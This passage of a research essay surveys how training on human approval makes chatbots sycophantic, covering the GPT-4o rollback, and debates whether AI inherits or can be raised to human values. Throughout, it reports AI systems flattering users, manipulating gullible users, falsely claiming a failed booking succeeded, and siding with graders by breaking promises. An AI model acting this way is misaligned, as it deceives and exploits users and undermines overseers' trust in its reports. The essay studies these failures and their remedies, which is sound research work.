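P(flattering answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_flattering − r_honest))

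For this to equal 0.55, the flattering answer must score ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20, more than the honest one. If training then finds the best balance between score and penalty, it changes the odds of a flattering answer like this:

new odds = old odds × e^(0.20 / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. The next table shows how often the chatbot would flatter the user after training, depending on how often it did so before.

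| Penalty strength (β) | Flattered 50% of the time before | Flattered 10% of the time before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 86% |

Although 45% of raters preferred the honest answer, users almost never get it if training only weakly penalizes the model for departing from its original behavior. The reward model scores the flattering answer a little higher every time, and training pushes the model toward the higher score. This can happen even if no rater is easy to manipulate, because a small average preference for flattery is enough.

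The same arithmetic strengthens good preferences. If raters also chose accurate answers over inaccurate ones 60% of the time, accuracy would be worth about 0.41, twice as much as flattery, and training would favour an accurate answer over a flattering but inaccurate one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how biased comparisons produce a biased reward, which then shapes the chatbot's behaviour. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises the argument as saying that agreement increases if the agreeing answers a model already tends to give earn higher rewards on average. It also cites Sharma and colleagues' analysis of real preference data, in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

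Training on human approval may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews conflicting evidence on whether models are already sycophantic before preference training. One study found that they were, but the result didn't hold for OpenAI's untuned models. Another compared 17 models and found that preference training amplified sycophancy, while larger size and training in reasoning reduced it. Researchers still disagree about how much raters are to blame, as the title of *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) suggests.

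Training on approval can also have effects unrelated to flattery. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained a chatbot to earn "love" reactions from users, and it began saying "bye!" more often, even in reply to gibberish. Users had usually left those reactions at the end of a conversation, so a goodbye predicted a reward. The chatbot also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions.

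### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

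The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the problem worse. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, by the software developer Simon Willison, quotes an earlier statement in which the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't report how much each contributed, so the thumbs-up reward is a plausible but unproven cause.

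User approval also misled OpenAI when it tested the update. The small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it, and the automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went by the users' reactions. A company that trains a model to please people will struggle to notice excessive flattery if it relies on users' approval to evaluate the result.

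### Training on users who can be swayed

Half a year before the rollback, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what training on thumbs-up ratings might do in the worst case. The experiments used small models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with other language models playing the users and supplying the ratings. When the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds of training. It encouraged drug use, agreed with extreme political views, and told users it had booked a flight when the booking had failed.

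In one version, only 2% of the users seeking emotional support would reward the chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit. The researchers gave these users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or over-reliant on the chatbot, and described the others as independent. The chatbot learned to encourage the harmful habit in the first group and to give the rest appropriate advice. Distinguishing between the two groups earned it the most approval from both, so it didn't need a plan to target anyone.

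Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity missed the problem because the chatbot responded to the test questions as it did to most users. Even when every simulated user had exploitable tastes, the test scores often barely changed.

The demonstration used invented people, and the researchers admit that one of their four settings was unrealistic. They argue that the result matters as long as a few real users would reward harmful answers. A study they cite by Wen and colleagues provides some evidence from real people. In that study, training on human ratings led models to mislead raters about whether answers were correct. OpenAI has since found that a deployed model can become more sycophantic when user ratings are among its rewards, but that flattery was obvious enough for the company to act within days. Far fewer people would notice if a chatbot manipulated one user in fifty.

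### Learning what the grader wants

Besides flattery, a model might learn the more general strategy of working out what earns a high score and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from four points in a single reinforcement learning run with no safety training.

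A model whose goal is to help users and one whose only goal is a high score behave identically as long as helping users earns the score. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader (the automated process that scores the model's work) preferred double quotation marks in code, while users preferred single ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy wrote code in the style the grader preferred in its documents, the model was following the grader.

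On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, both in conflicts with users and in conflicts with OpenAI's leadership. The versions differed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main tests, but results on the other two were mixed.

Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the task. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewarded finished tasks, and 9% if they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it had seen any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. During training, the model's honesty came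 to depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

The study isn't direct evidence about emotional manipulation, because the grader in these documents scored code and had no feelings to exploit. These versions of the model also lacked the safety training that developers normally add. But if the score came from people's approval, a model with this tendency would have a reason to seek approval by whatever worked, including praising people or making them feel guilty. It might also avoid flattery on a sycophancy test because it predicted a penalty, and then flatter users elsewhere.

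### How well the remedies work

Replacing users' ratings with those of trained raters should help in some cases. Experts can recognise a pleasing but false answer, and Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about a paid rater, so it can't tailor its flattery to that person. But raters have no established answer to check against when the question is whether someone should apologise to their sister, and experts may enjoy agreement as much as anyone else.

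Another approach is to ask for ratings later. *RLHS* (2025) trained chatbots on feedback given after a simulation had shown how their advice turned out, then tested them with people in a shopping task. When people learned the outcome, their satisfaction with a chatbot trained on immediate ratings dropped sharply, while satisfaction with the one trained on delayed feedback showed no detectable drop. Shopping suits this method because a buyer soon finds out whether a product has the promised features. But the effects of bad advice about a marriage may take years to appear, and the person may never learn how the alternative would have gone.

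Developers can also penalise sycophancy directly. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that very few training examples looked sycophantic on their own, which may be why removing suspect examples or penalising single answers didn't help. The researchers instead found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to sycophancy and penalised the model for relying on it. With this penalty, sycophancy didn't increase during training, and the model kept the other benefits of learning from people's preferences.

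*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) replaces human ratings with a reward based on comparing several of the model's own answers to the same question. On one set of questions, this cut sycophancy from 23% to 4% and raised accuracy from 80% to 93%. The reward favours whatever the model's knowledge best supports, so it would also preserve the model's mistakes. The result is promising for factual questions, but it doesn't show that the method would stop a chatbot from telling an angry user that they did nothing wrong.

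Warmth may make sycophancy harder to remove. The steering vector that Kirk and colleagues used to make chatbots warmer also made them more sycophantic, and Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training for warmth can have a similar effect (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, 2026). A company that sells warm chatbots may therefore have to correct for flattery separately.

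Written principles alone have a weak record of preventing flattery and manipulation. OpenAI's Model Spec, which publicly describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April 2025 update. Williams and colleagues had a second model screen the training conversations, in one case using a written list of principles. Screening often reduced the harm but sometimes produced subtler manipulation. For example, the booking chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk users out of travelling. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests but did little to stop the harmful advice. Principles are more likely to work if a company tests for violations and delays a release when it finds them, as OpenAI promised to do after the rollback.

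Leaving the problem to users looks even less promising, since most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment chose the sycophantic chatbot after trying the alternatives. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed what people thought of a sycophantic chatbot but did not protect their judgement. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their participants' standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. The average model was about as sycophantic as the study's ordinary chatbot, and newer models were not clearly better or worse than older ones.

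## The claim that AI inherits human values from human data

A language model learns to predict a vast amount of human writing before it learns from people's approval. Some researchers argue that it picks up human values from this writing, so getting an AI to care about what people care about may be easier than it sounds. How easily AI can steer people's feelings matters to this argument because people write the text and judge the results.

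### Three versions of the claim

In their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* (Samin, 2023) quotes their argument that human values can't be very complex, because almost everyone in a society understands them and children learn them within a few years. Science can keep getting more complex because specialists divide up the work, but everyone has to learn basic moral rules, such as not stealing. Pope and Belrose therefore expect an AI to learn morality before it is capable enough to be dangerous, and then to help people keep it moral.

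In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth (2020) made a more technical argument with far less confidence. A system that learns to predict the world can't track every molecule, so it relies on concepts that summarise whatever matters at a distance, which Wentworth calls natural abstractions. The concept of a tree is one, because it leaves out the exact position of each molecule in the trunk, which makes no difference to anything far away. Neural networks often represent trees very simply, for instance with a single neuron, although nobody designed them to.

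Wentworth gave a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values. Developers could then train such a network on feedback about what people want, and it might score well by using that representation. Wentworth gave this second step only a 10% to 20% chance even if the representation existed, which makes the chance of both 7% to 14%. The essay's own overall estimate is about 10%, and perhaps half that in the long run.

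*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) is the newest version of this claim and comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. It compares a language model to an author. To predict the text of a novel or a quarrel on a web forum, the model has to represent what the people in it want and believe, so it learns to simulate a huge range of real people, fictional characters and AIs. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, which users talk to. On this account, a chatbot can have human values in roughly the way that a character in a story has them. But the model also learns to simulate swindlers and tyrants, so the developer still has to select a good character.

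The inheritance claim needs five premises:

1. Human text records human values.
2. A model that predicts the text well represents those values.
3. The model comes to act on the values it represents.
4. Later training preserves them.
5. The values are a target that the AI's own influence does not move.

Most of the published debate is about whether a model that represents values will act on them. Evidence that people's feelings can be steered matters more to the other steps, especially the last.

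### What human text records

A model that predicts all kinds of human writing well has to learn the difference between what people profess and what they do, because that writing includes diaries, court transcripts and complaints about hypocrites. This is a reply to the obvious objection that text is a poor record of values because people write for an audience and tend to make themselves look good.

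A newer problem is that people's feelings can be steered, and human data now includes feelings that social media feeds and chatbots have already shaped. X's ranking system favours angry posts, and Epstein and colleagues found that the posts it promotes tend to go against users' stated values. People reply to those posts, and their replies can become training text for the next model.

Chatbots affect the training text more directly. Marks and colleagues report that information about earlier chatbots appears to influence the characters that current assistants play. They expect that if a developer left an assistant's emotional language alone, the assistant would mostly copy expressions common in the training text, especially those of previous assistants. A companion chatbot that was effusive with its users in 2025 could therefore help teach a later model to talk the same way. Developers can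 also use this influence to improve an assistant's behavior. In an experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, adding more descriptions of well-behaved AIs to the training text made the finished assistant behave better, while adding descriptions of malign ones made it behave worse.

This contamination weakens the premise without defeating it, because no record of uninfluenced human values ever existed. *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the related point that people get their values partly from whichever ideas spread best in their society. Yudkowsky and Soares think that slavery mostly ended with the help of a Christian belief that all souls are equal before God, and that this belief may have spread because it gave Christians a reason to send out missionaries. Preachers, pamphlets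 and advertisements influenced people long before feeds did, and much of the writing that models learn from is older than any feed.

Human data could also be worrying if it records human values accurately. Dale and Saad write in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that humanity's moral track record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences (making it act on them) could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. They also discuss the argument that natural selection shaped some human values in a way that gives us reason to doubt them. For example, people may feel that strangers matter less than relatives because that feeling helped their ancestors' genes to spread, which is not evidence that strangers do matter less. Dale and Saad's worry is compatible with the claim that AI inherits human values, but it makes that inheritance less desirable.

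### Knowing about kindness and being kind

Few people in this dispute deny that a model can represent human values. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024) reports that most of the language models tested, all now old, generally chose the common-sense answer to clear moral questions, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian. In ambiguous cases, such as whether to tell a white lie, most showed no clear preference. Soares, in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023), wrote that an AI's ability to work out what humans want "was never under dispute".

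A model can represent values somewhere without making them easy to find. Wentworth points out that a simulation of every molecule in a person would contain everything there is to know about that person's values, but nobody could identify the part that held them. Language models seem easier to read. Marks and colleagues describe patterns of internal activity that respond to sycophancy, secrecy or sarcasm in human writing, and that produce the same trait in the Assistant when researchers activate them.

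The fact that human feelings can be manipulated is no reason to doubt that models represent human values. A person who gives in to a guilt trip is still predictable, so a good model of people will include how guilt trips work. If anything, knowing what people care about makes it easier for a system to manipulate them.

A model that represents human values may not act on them, just as a con artist may understand kindness better than most of their victims do without being kind. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, another page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that learning from human text helps, but not by much. A model learns about words such as "love" and "friendship" because this helps it predict the next word, and Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason why it should then pursue those things in the way people mean them. They compare the improvement to asking monkeys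 at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet* instead of all of Shakespeare, which makes the odds enormously better but still hopeless.

Their best-known argument is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more descendants, yet people invented birth control. As Soares puts it, they understood the facts about reproduction but wanted other things. An AI might likewise know what its trainers wanted and pursue something else once it had the chance. Samin describes how training could allow this. Developers train models by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its score. A capable AI with almost any goal could see that a high score served that goal, so training would improve its ability to score well without changing the goal much.

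Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that text carries whatever makes people kind. They guess that people wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe because early humans predicted one another by using their own brains as a template, and came to feel some of what they imagined others feeling. This shortcut worked because the brains were so similar. A language model has no body or humanlike brain to start from, so it has to learn about people from scratch, and it can learn that stubbed toes hurt without anything like a wince. They compare this to a robot arm, which works without blood. If they are right, a model can learn to predict the empathetic behavior recorded in human writing without having empathy itself.

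Pope replied that Soares had missed the argument. He and Belrose had argued that human values are easy for a model to learn, internalise and connect to its decisions, so an AI would be aligned before it was powerful enough to destroy civilisation. Pope also rejected the analogy with evolution, because gradient descent and natural selection differ in the details that explain why people came to want birth control.

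Steven Byrnes, a critic of Pope, supports him on one point in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023). Byrnes explains that a language model that has had only its first stage of training outputs the text it predicts, so there is no obvious gap between its predicting a kind reply and giving one, whereas a person can expect one thing and want another. Byrnes doesn't find this very reassuring, because he thinks the most powerful future AI will work more like a brain, with wants that are separate from its predictions. He argues that Pope and Belrose's essay would not apply to such a system.

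Experiments on today's models suggest that their moral concepts are connected to their behaviour. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code that users hadn't asked for, it also began to express a desire to harm people. This wider change disappeared when they trained it on the same code but had the users ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what sort of character would write such code. Someone who sabotages a customer's program is probably malicious, while someone who writes insecure code on request is following instructions. If a model's moral knowledge had nothing to do with how it acts, training it on code would be unlikely to change its whole character. The same connection means that a small amount of bad training can make a model much worse.

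There may also be more to the model than the character. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views, from one on which the model is a neutral simulator with no goals of its own to one on which something alien plays the Assistant as a role and could drop it. In one of their experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a message in which a user tossed a coin to choose between a task the Assistant likes and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The model made the coin land on the preferred task 88% of the time and on the other 1%. Over many such tests, the version without later training stayed close to 50%. The Assistant's preferences evidently influenced the model even when it was writing the user's words. These preferences were good, but the result makes it harder to treat the model as a neutral simulator.

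So a model can know about kindness without being kind, but this doesn't show that models that learn from human text will be unkind. The evidence that people's feelings can be steered also doesn't refute the premise that models come to act on human values. That premise is about what happens inside the model, and an AI could be sincerely kind even if people are very easy to fool.

### What later training preserves

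Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect later training to preserve any decent values, or at least decent characters, that a model starts with. First, many developers believe that this training mostly draws out abilities the model already has, though Marks and colleagues expect this reason to weaken as companies do more of it. Second, reusing a character the model can already play is a simpler way to score well than building a new kind of agent.

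The usual objection is that feedback is only a stand-in for what people value. Wentworth imagined an odd way a model might learn those values anyway. If the feedback is so noisy that the model can't learn the quirks of the people giving it, its best guess at the right answer may be its own representation of human values. Wentworth wasn't sure that any level of noise would be high enough to hide the quirks but low enough for the model to learn anything.

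Susceptibility to flattery narrows that range. If one rater marks down a good answer because they are tired and another because they misread it, the mistakes mostly cancel out. But many raters like flattery, and because this always biases their ratings in the same direction, it doesn't cancel out. Training on human approval can strengthen even a slight preference for flattery, so a model that began with a fair idea of honesty could learn to disregard it whenever the truth might hurt the user.

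Rewarding flattery might also make a model less honest in other ways. An assistant could keep its instructions secret by falsely saying that it doesn't know them or by truthfully saying that it can't share them. Marks and colleagues predict that rewarding the false answer would teach the model that the Assistant is the kind of character who lies. By the same reasoning, rewarding praise for a bad poem could make a model less honest about a medical test. This is a prediction from their theory, but it follows the same pattern as the experiment with insecure code.

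Training a model to hold users' attention could do harm even if every character it plays is pleasant. Marks and colleagues imagine a developer who trains an assistant to keep users engaged. The model might learn to switch between characters until it found one that held the user's interest, such as a flirt for one user and a worried friend for another. The system as a whole would behave as if it aimed to keep people talking, even though none of the characters had that aim. Checking the Assistant's values would therefore miss the problem.

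A model can also drift out of character during use. Marks and colleagues cite work by Lu and others, who located the usual Assistant character in models' internal activity and found that some conversations could make a model drift away from it. These included emotional conversations, which people have when they confide in AI companions.

Developers can still preserve inherited human values, because they choose what to reward, and training on approval also strengthens people's liking for accuracy. Some of the warmth that might look inherited is also a company's decision. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary for general readers, acknowledges that the company trains Claude to respond warmly. Developers can also train for candour if they are willing to accept lower ratings from some users.

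### When an AI can change what people want

Even an AI that had learned human values and sincerely tried to serve them would face another problem if its behaviour could change what people want.

Maya, a hypothetical user, has a chatbot that can act as a plain assistant or an affectionate companion. At first, she rates a month with the assistant 6 out of 10 and a month with the companion 4, because she finds its endearments silly. After a month with the companion, she would rate another month with it 8 and a month with the assistant 3. A month with the assistant wouldn't change her ratings. If the AI's goal is to serve Maya's preferences over a year, should it serve the ones she has now or the ones it could give her?

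Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set up this kind of problem mathematically. An AI normally learns to maximise the sum of R over time, where R is a fixed score for each thing it does. Carroll and colleagues replace R with R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Because the AI's actions can change θ, a developer has to decide which θ does the scoring. Three natural choices give these totals for Maya's year:

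| Whose judgement scores the year | Plain assistant | Companion | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's at the start | 12 × 6 = 72 | 12 × 4 = 48 | Plain assistant |
| Maya's at the time, month by month | 12 × 6 = 72 | 4 + 11 × 8 = 92 | Companion |
| Maya's at the end | 12 × 6 = 72 | 12 × 8 = 96 | Companion |

Scoring each month by how Maya feels at the time gives the AI a reason to change her, even though it seems fair because she is the one living through it. The first month with the companion scores 2 points lower than with the plain assistant, and every later month scores 2 points higher, so the companion's total is higher from the third month on. Carroll and colleagues proved a general version of this result for cases with two states of mind and a change that can't be undone. An AI that plans far enough ahead will always bring about the change if the person's average score afterward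 is higher than the best they could have had without it. They argue that feeds that learn to maximise clicks over time implicitly use this kind of score.

Relying on Maya's judgement at the end of the year gives the AI even more freedom, because her original objections no longer count at all. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary training on human approval resembles this case. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so the answer can influence their judgement by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving something out.

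Whether it is safer to stick to Maya's first judgement depends on when the AI meets her. If it learned her preferences after she had spent a month with the companion, it would keep her using the companion and would have a reason to win her back if she began to tire of it. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. In their example, Charlie's therapy chatbot learns what he wants while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, and it goes on encouraging them after he might have begun to question them. Another of their characters, Derek, longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. An AI that served only his original ambition would turn him into a poet and keep him at it.

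Carroll and colleagues examined five other rules, which also fail in some cases. An AI could plan only one step ahead, which would leave Maya with the plain assistant. But a short-sighted AI may also favour clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later. The AI could score everything by the preferences Maya would have developed without it, or it could avoid changing how her preferences develop at all. Both rules protect her from the companion, but they also lose the improvements that a good tutor or therapist can make in what someone wants. Developers could declare one of Maya's judgements the correct one, but they would have to justify choosing it.

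The remaining rule, the most cautious, allows the AI to act only if, by every judgement Maya could come to hold, the result is at least as good as having no AI. If she would now prefer no chatbot to the companion, and would later prefer no chatbot to the plain assistant, neither version passes on its own. In several of the examples Carroll and colleagues tested, this rule allowed the AI only to do nothing.

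We can't tell from the numbers in the table which of Maya's judgements the AI should serve. If the companion were a running coach, whom she disliked at first and would hate to lose after a month, every number would stay the same, but few people would think the coach had wronged her. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, where changing the story can make the same influence look welcome.

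The weight Maya's later judgement deserves depends on how she came to change her mind. If she discovered that talking through her day helped her sleep, her later judgement rests on something she has learned, and the AI has good reason to respect it. If the companion won her over by pretending to miss her, it bypassed her reasoning, and her earlier judgement should count for more. Her rating is 8 in both cases, so an AI that learns only from ratings can't distinguish the two. Asking her whether she is glad she changed her mind may not help either. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks an AI to help her eat healthily. It finds that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging her does, and by the end she is truly content eating fast food.

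Steerable feelings therefore weaken the inheritance claim most by undermining its premise that an AI's influence leaves its target unchanged. This problem remains even if the AI cares about people, since an AI that cared only about Maya's satisfaction would have a reason to make her easier to satisfy.

The best reply is that people value more than satisfaction. They have written against flatterers and seducers for centuries, and a model that had inherited their values would share that disapproval. It would decline to plead with Maya, even if the pleading might eventually make her happy. This is a good answer for crude manipulation, but it helps less when an AI is honestly warm, Maya gradually grows fond of it, and people disagree about whether that is good for her.

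### Why the problem may be smaller than it looks

Maya's complete change of heart is also much larger than the average effects found in trials. A month with a warm chatbot raised people's interest in future AI companionship by about 6 points out of 100, and changes to feeds have had little or no lasting effect on mood. If a month with the companion raised Maya's rating of it only from 4 to 5, a year with it would score 59 when judged month by month, compared with 72 for the plain assistant, and the scores would give the AI no incentive to change her.

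That is reassuring about the chatbots in those trials, but less so about a system that could try different approaches on each user for years and keep whatever worked. Averages can also hide a few people like Maya, and finding them would be enough for an AI that adapts to each person.

People change one another's preferences too. Friends talk each other into hobbies, and parents try to get their children to like vegetables. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI may be able to help people in acceptable ways, because people already help each other in ways that most of us find acceptable, even without a theory of whose preferences count when preferences change. The comparison is limited, however, because a friend who changes you is usually open to being changed in return and can't try to change millions of people at once.

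Values may also be steadier than the feelings researchers have measured. Schwartz (2022), a psychologist who studies values across cultures, describes them as beliefs that apply across situations, unlike attitudes to particular things. An hour of infuriating posts can spoil someone's afternoon without making them care less about honesty. Maya's preference for the companion is an attitude to a product, and she might still value friendship as she did before. But Schwartz also regards values as inseparable from feeling, and *Social Values and Norms*, an encyclopedia article, notes that values tend to persist but can change. The trials lasted weeks and mostly measured feelings and opinions, so they can't show how ten years with a companion would affect someone's idea of friendship.

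It also matters which values an AI has to get right. Yudkowsky and Soares call caring in exactly the right way a narrow target. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* replies that a safe AI needn't want the same long-term future as people do. It mainly has to refuse to go rogue, and its reasons for refusing need not be especially human. That standard is harder to change by making users fond of a chatbot. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a large majority of people, despite their disagreements, would choose for life on Earth to continue, and nothing in the research on feeds and companions suggests that a chatbot could talk most people out of that. A chatbot could more easily change how much companionship people want from machines.

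## The claim that AI can be raised to share human values

One hope is that AI will inherit human values from what people have already written. Another is that people can teach an AI its values by setting an example, rewarding good behaviour, correcting bad behaviour and perhaps caring for it. This method depends partly on the carer's feelings, so it matters how easily the AI can influence those feelings.

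### From the child machine to *Raising AI*

Alan Turing introduced the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation, and in the same paper suggested educating a machine. Turing (1950) estimated that sixty programmers might write a suitable program in fifty years "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". As a quicker method, he suggested writing a simple "child machine" and teaching it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If one child machine learned badly, the programmers could change the design and try again, as in evolution, but with an experimenter's judgement replacing natural selection.

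Turing's machine would learn partly from rewards and punishments, which made its latest behaviour more or less likely to recur. Neither required the machine to feel anything. But each signal carries little information. Identifying one letter of the alphabet takes nearly five yes-or-no answers, so a pupil who knew no English would need about 4,700 answers to learn a poem of 1,000 letters. Turing therefore also wanted "unemotional" channels through which the teacher could give instructions in a language.

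Turing wanted a machine that could converse and didn't propose upbringing as a way to make it good, but two of his remarks bear on values. He expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the pupil, and he described learning as a search for behaviour that "will satisfy the teacher". Pupils with quite different aims might satisfy the same teacher.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the family metaphor famous with his 1988 book *Mind Children*. According to the publisher's synopsis of his later book *Robot*, on Blackwell's website, he predicts that intelligent machines will "learn our skills, and share our goals and values". He expected them to replace humanity eventually, and thought people would welcome this as parents welcome a child's success. He also expected many people to upload their minds into computers, an idea that still has followers. Spinney (2026), in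 *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, describes a Silicon Valley dinner whose host told the guests, all from the AI industry, that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically. Uploading, however, would transfer a person's values by copying their mind, so it doesn't depend on whether a machine can learn values from a parent.

The economist Robin Hanson goes further in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) and calls future AIs literally our descendants. He uses "genes" to mean whatever shapes our behaviour and that of our descendants, and argues that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. Developers are now giving AIs tendencies to value things like friendship, law and laughter, and he expects AIs that build other AIs to pass these on. He therefore thinks that fighting AIs because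 they seem strange is an evolutionary mistake.

Hanson also wants these descendants to be free to choose what they become, so his argument is no guarantee that they will keep human values. It is mainly a reason to mind less if they don't. Someone could accept that AIs are descendants and still want to be sure of surviving them.

In *An Excerpt from Raising AI*, from his 2025 book, the computer scientist De Kai argues that everyone has to act as a parent and role model to AIs because AIs mimic and amplify what people do. He blames "badly raised AIs" for spreading fear and hatred and for manipulating people's unconscious minds through feeds and chatbots. But the people he asks to set an example are also the people being manipulated. A feed that provokes an angry reply and then counts it as interest is learning from behavior it helped to produce.

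*Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a 2026 review of the book, objects that children also copy classmates and neighbours, who aren't their parents. Parents take responsibility for a child and control its early surroundings, and users can do neither for an AI. The review instead compares the engineers who train a model to parents in early childhood, the companies that deploy it to parents in later childhood, and users to the surrounding community. This comparison fits today's chatbots better, although companies sometimes use users' ratings in training, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

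### Hinton's AI mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, reverses the roles, arguing that AI should be the mother and people the children. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’* that Hinton told a conference in August 2025 any smart AI agent will try to stay alive and gain control. He therefore looked for a case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, and found only "a mother being controlled by her baby".

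Hinton's proposal would have developers build care into the AI, as evolution built it into mothers, rather than raise the AI to care. He is also asking for an AI that people can steer emotionally, since a baby's cry works only because it affects the mother. Even then, a baby's control is narrow, since it can get fed at night but can't decide where the family lives.

A mother can steer her child in almost everything. Hinton has suggested that a superintelligent AI could control people as an adult controls a three-year-old, by offering the equivalent of sweets (TechCentral.ie, 2026). An AI that cared for people as a mother does might do this for their own good, but it would still be manipulating them.

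Hinton thinks most AI mothers would choose to keep their maternal instinct because they wouldn't want us to die. This argument is reasonable for an AI that already cares about people and can foresee the effects of changing itself. It doesn't explain how to create that care, or show that it would survive a long series of small changes. Hinton also questioned in October 2026 whether developers could make a protective disposition that would last in a system able to rewrite its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*.

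### What raising an AI would require

If people are to be the parents, the argument needs four premises:

1. Children gain their values through upbringing.
2. An AI in training is enough like a child.
3. The carer's responses correct it reliably.
4. The bond runs both ways, so that the AI comes to care about the people raising it.

The first is partly true. Children pick up the language, the manners and often the religion of the people who raise them. But studies of twins and adopted children have generally found that growing up in the same home explains little of why adults' personalities differ. Most of those homes were fairly ordinary, so the studies don't show that neglect is harmless. They suggest that parents have less control over a child's character than many parents suppose, even though parent and child have the same kind of brain.

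It is hard to confirm from the outside that correction has worked. In the conversation *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, the writer Scott Alexander describes a child whose parents punish it for stealing. The child learns some mixture of "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing", and a parent who sees no more thefts can't tell which lesson the child learned. In the promise-breaking test by Højmark and colleagues, a model's honesty likewise came to depend more on its estimate of what the grader rewarded, though one experiment can't show how often correction fails in this way.

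The trials by Kirk and colleagues support the claim that people bond with AI, but the claim that AI bonds with them is conjecture. Someone raising an AI may easily believe it, because warm chatbots also made people slightly more likely to think that AI is conscious, even though the chatbots' displays of feeling were poor evidence of consciousness.

### The detached lever

The best-known objection to the second premise is Yudkowsky's. His 2008 essay *Detached Lever Fallacy*, on the website Read the Sequences, begins with a plot from a television show. A starship captain captures an alien ship that can fly straight through asteroids, pulls out the lever that controls this ability and installs it on his own ship, where it works. A real lever would do nothing without the machinery behind it. Yudkowsky thinks love and discipline are such levers. People notice them because they vary from family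 to family, but forget that they depend on machinery in the child's brain, since it is always there.

Yudkowsky supports this with a point from biology. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always has thick fur, because it must also sense the cold and respond by growing fur. Someone who sees the fur appear may attribute it entirely to the weather. Likewise, a child who becomes kind in a kind home needs a brain that responds to kindness by becoming kind, perhaps because returning kindness benefited our ancestors. "Try raising a fish as a Mormon," he suggests, to appreciate how much the brain contributes. The brain also does more than copy its surroundings. Children who grow up hearing an unsystematic mixture of languages turn it into a creole, a new language with a proper grammar.

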